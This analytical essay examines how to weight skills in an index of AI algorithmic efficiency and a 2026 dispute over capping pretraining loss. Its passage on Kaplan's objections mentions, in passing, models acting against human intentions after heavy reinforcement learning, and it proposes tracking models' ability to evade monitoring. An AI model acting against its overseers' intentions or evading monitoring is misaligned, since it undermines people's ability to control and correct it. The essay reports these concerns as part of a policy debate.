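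The factor of two arises because a weight that moves steadily from its old value to its new one is, on average, halfway between them. A chained index therefore captures half of the shift, whereas someone with the final preferences would have applied the new weight all along. The AI example works the same way, except that priorities moved towards skills that improved quickly. With a single link and an elasticity of 1, the Törnqvist formula raises the gain from 12.8 to 24.2, a factor of 1.9. Applying the year-2 priorities throughout raises it by another factor of 1.9, to 45.7.

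Redding and Weinstein (2020), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indices with Taste Shocks*, count the change in taste itself as a gain or loss. If shoppers come to like a coffee twice as much, each cup is worth two of the old ones to them, as if its price had halved. They show that the Sato–Vartia index, the standard index for buyers with a constant elasticity, then overstates the rise in the cost of living. When people come to like a product more, its price falls relative to its value to them and its share of spending rises, but the index gives such price falls too little weight.

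Applied to compute requirements, their formula for the gain is

$$\ln G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln m_i - \frac{1}{\sigma-1}\ln\frac{s_i^t}{s_i^0}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of skills. For the three-skill developer with an elasticity of 2, the gain is 19.6, below the figure for either set of fixed priorities.

This result requires comparing how much the developer likes a skill at two dates, which no data can show directly. Redding and Weinstein assume that the average logarithm of taste strength across all products stays constant. Assuming instead that the developer's taste for text stayed constant would give a gain of 32, while assuming constant taste for agentic work would give 6.3.

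The method is also a poor fit for an efficiency index. Suppose the developer's priorities moved from 80/15/5 to 20/40/40 while every compute requirement stayed the same. The formula would give a gain of 0.57, a 43% fall in efficiency, even though only the priorities had changed. The approach is defensible for the cost of living, because a household may well be better or worse off when its tastes change. For algorithms, fixing the priorities and stating their date seems clearly better.

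### Where the emphasis has gone

The invented developer moves from text towards reasoning and agentic work. There are good reasons to think real developers did too, though nobody can state precisely how much weight they gave each skill.

The growth in compute for reinforcement learning is the most direct evidence. In late 2024, the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably added less than 20% to the compute of its base model. By mid-2025, the reinforcement learning behind xAI's Grok 4 used roughly as much compute as its pretraining. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

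Better data are starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic expects that this allocation would shift if developers agreed to slow down together. A regulation or agreement could therefore change the index weights even if no skill became cheaper or more in demand.

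Usage has moved in the same direction. *State of AI*, a study published by the marketplace OpenRouter in December 2025, reports that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. This overstates the change in what people want, because programming requests tend to include a lot of existing code and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately programmers. Inference shares are also a poor substitute for training shares, for the reasons given earlier. Still, longer prompts are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold rise in less than a year.

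Scores on capability indices began rising faster at about the time developers turned to reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

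These figures show faster progress on what the benchmarks cover, but the change of emphasis has to be inferred, and comparing tests helps with that. Epoch AI examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, which may explain the difference. However, there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a small acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

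nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later. If that is right, a single industry-wide set of weights would be wrong for at least one of the two companies during most of 2025.

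Substitution and changing priorities probably both contributed to these shifts, but how much each contributed is unknown. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the compute needed to train reasoning, which by itself would draw compute towards reasoning if skills are good substitutes. Customers also started paying for programming agents, which is closer to a change in priorities, although they could only do so once agents worked. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could reflect different aims or just different know-how.

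### The dispute over pretraining loss

In late 2026 the choice of skill became a policy question. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the many techniques AI developers use only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. On this view, the key to understanding progress in AI is progress in training better predictors, which perplexity measures.

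Pachocki supports this with the capabilities that appeared as log-perplexity fell on OpenAI's own test data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the main values at roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The post acknowledges that writing out intermediate steps doesn't lower perplexity, so the measure deliberately leaves out much of what makes a reasoning model useful.

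Pachocki's claim is about how skills are produced. If the other skills grow out of text prediction, measuring text prediction should be enough. It can then be given all the weight, as it is here, even if people don't value it for its own sake.

The choice of weights matters more if loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026, as METR estimates. The fit by Cotra, Denain and their co-author doesn't include OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one.

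If the compute multiplier for text rose from 2 a year to 128 (seven times the rate in logarithms), a geometric index for that year would rise by a factor of 28 with the three-skill developer's year-0 weights and 2.3 with its year-2 weights. Real multipliers may have changed by far less, since physical compute also lowers loss.

One commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks compute and delayed research explain much of the break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and caught up by applying two years of ordinary research at once and using the extra compute it had accumulated. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true. If it is, an index based on OpenAI's models would show too little progress in 2024 and 2025 and too much in 2026, while the industry's best methods may have improved more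 evenly over those years.

Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Ord has also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, and OpenAI's sample consists of code. Ivanov found that this matters little, at least among open models, because perplexities on code, web text and other data correlate strongly and give similar results.

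Another puzzle is that loss broke its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, did not. A METR note from December 2026, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note went through less review than its usual reports.

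Replying for Anthropic, chief science officer Kaplan grants that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The Japanese site behind oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's evidence on the missed gains, with scores on an Anthropic version of the capabilities index:

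| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal loss.

Kaplan argues that a developer could manipulate the reported loss, changing its training or the format of the evaluation to make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. The figures also come from each company's own code, so one can compare the slopes of different companies' curves but not their levels.

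Kaplan's last objection, about safety, is that models may be more likely to act against human intentions if developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica mentions another problem, that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

The table of scores is a strong argument against using loss alone, since a common source can't by itself explain a 22-point gap between models with equal loss. But the table doesn't refute Pachocki's claim about where the ability comes from. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in capability scores among open reasoning models, and nearly half of the trend disappears when loss is held fixed.

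Kaplan proposes to track three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Neither company has stated its position as a set of weights. A rough translation into the three skills, with the multipliers of 8, 100 and 50, would be:

| What the measure tracks | Text | Reasoning | Agentic work | Two-year gain |
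|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (OpenAI's proposal, METR's loss trend) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Capability of the finished model (Anthropic) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 71 |
| AI's contribution to AI research (Anthropic), METR's time horizon | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

The even split in the middle row is an assumption, because the weights in a capability index depend on its mix of benchmarks. Evading monitoring has no row because it isn't one of the three skills.

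Pachocki and Kaplan could both avoid averaging. Pachocki's proposal allows limits on loss and other measurements. If each measurement had its own limit, a developer would have to stop at the first limit it reached. The companies would then need to agree on a level for each measurement instead of a weight, which might be easier because a level can correspond to a specific danger.

### Whether old gains still count

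A change of priorities also raises the question of how to treat past progress. Cunningham and colleagues model algorithmic efficiency as a single stock that researchers add to. New improvements build on the existing level, and nothing in the stock expires.

They use this framework to ask whether AI could sustain its own acceleration without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that AI could do this if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the current figure is 9% and rising. The framework assumes that efficiency gains feed into the capabilities that matter for research, and they warn that this link could weaken.

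On the opposing view, an old gain keeps compounding only if developers can still use the technique in their leading models and it still improves something they care about. A refinement that works only in LSTMs fails the first condition, because leading developers no longer train LSTMs. An improvement that lowers loss but does nothing for agentic work would fail the second if most valuable skills came directly from reinforcement learning. Pretraining would still be needed to get a model started, but making it more efficient would matter less.

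On this view, an old technique can't be defended on the grounds that it helps a small model match a much older one with very little compute. Someone who holds it would also doubt that a single multiplier for 2014 to 2025 means anything, because nobody could train even a weaker version of the leading 2025 models with 2014 methods and 2025 compute.

Old gains are permanent in a chained index. In the three-skill example, text's fourfold improvement in the first year multiplies the chained index by $4^{0.65}$, or about 2.5, and that factor remains even if text's weight later falls to zero. In an index that used year-2 weights throughout, the same improvement would contribute a factor of $4^{0.2}$, or about 1.3, and with no weight on text it would have no effect.

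But research on text prediction can still have been useful even if text has a weight of zero. If Pachocki is right that later training harnesses what pretraining provides, a better pretraining method also reduces the compute needed for agentic work. That benefit is then part of the agentic multiplier, regardless of the weight on text, and adding it under text as well would count it twice.

A developer could test each old improvement separately by training a current system without it and measuring how much more compute the system needs to reach the same time horizon. If it needs twice as much, the improvement still counts as a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but on small models and measuring loss instead of time horizon. There seem to be no published tests for agentic work at the scale of the leading models, where each test would be very expensive.

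In 2025 it was easier to argue that an index should stop counting pretraining gains, because OpenAI's models had improved a great deal over the previous two years while their loss had hardly changed. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and the breakthroughs in mathematics came from a model with much lower loss. Reinforcement learning surely contributed to those breakthroughs too, but they suggest that efficient text prediction still matters for the most advanced skills, and that an index that dropped it in 2025 would have had to restore it a year later.
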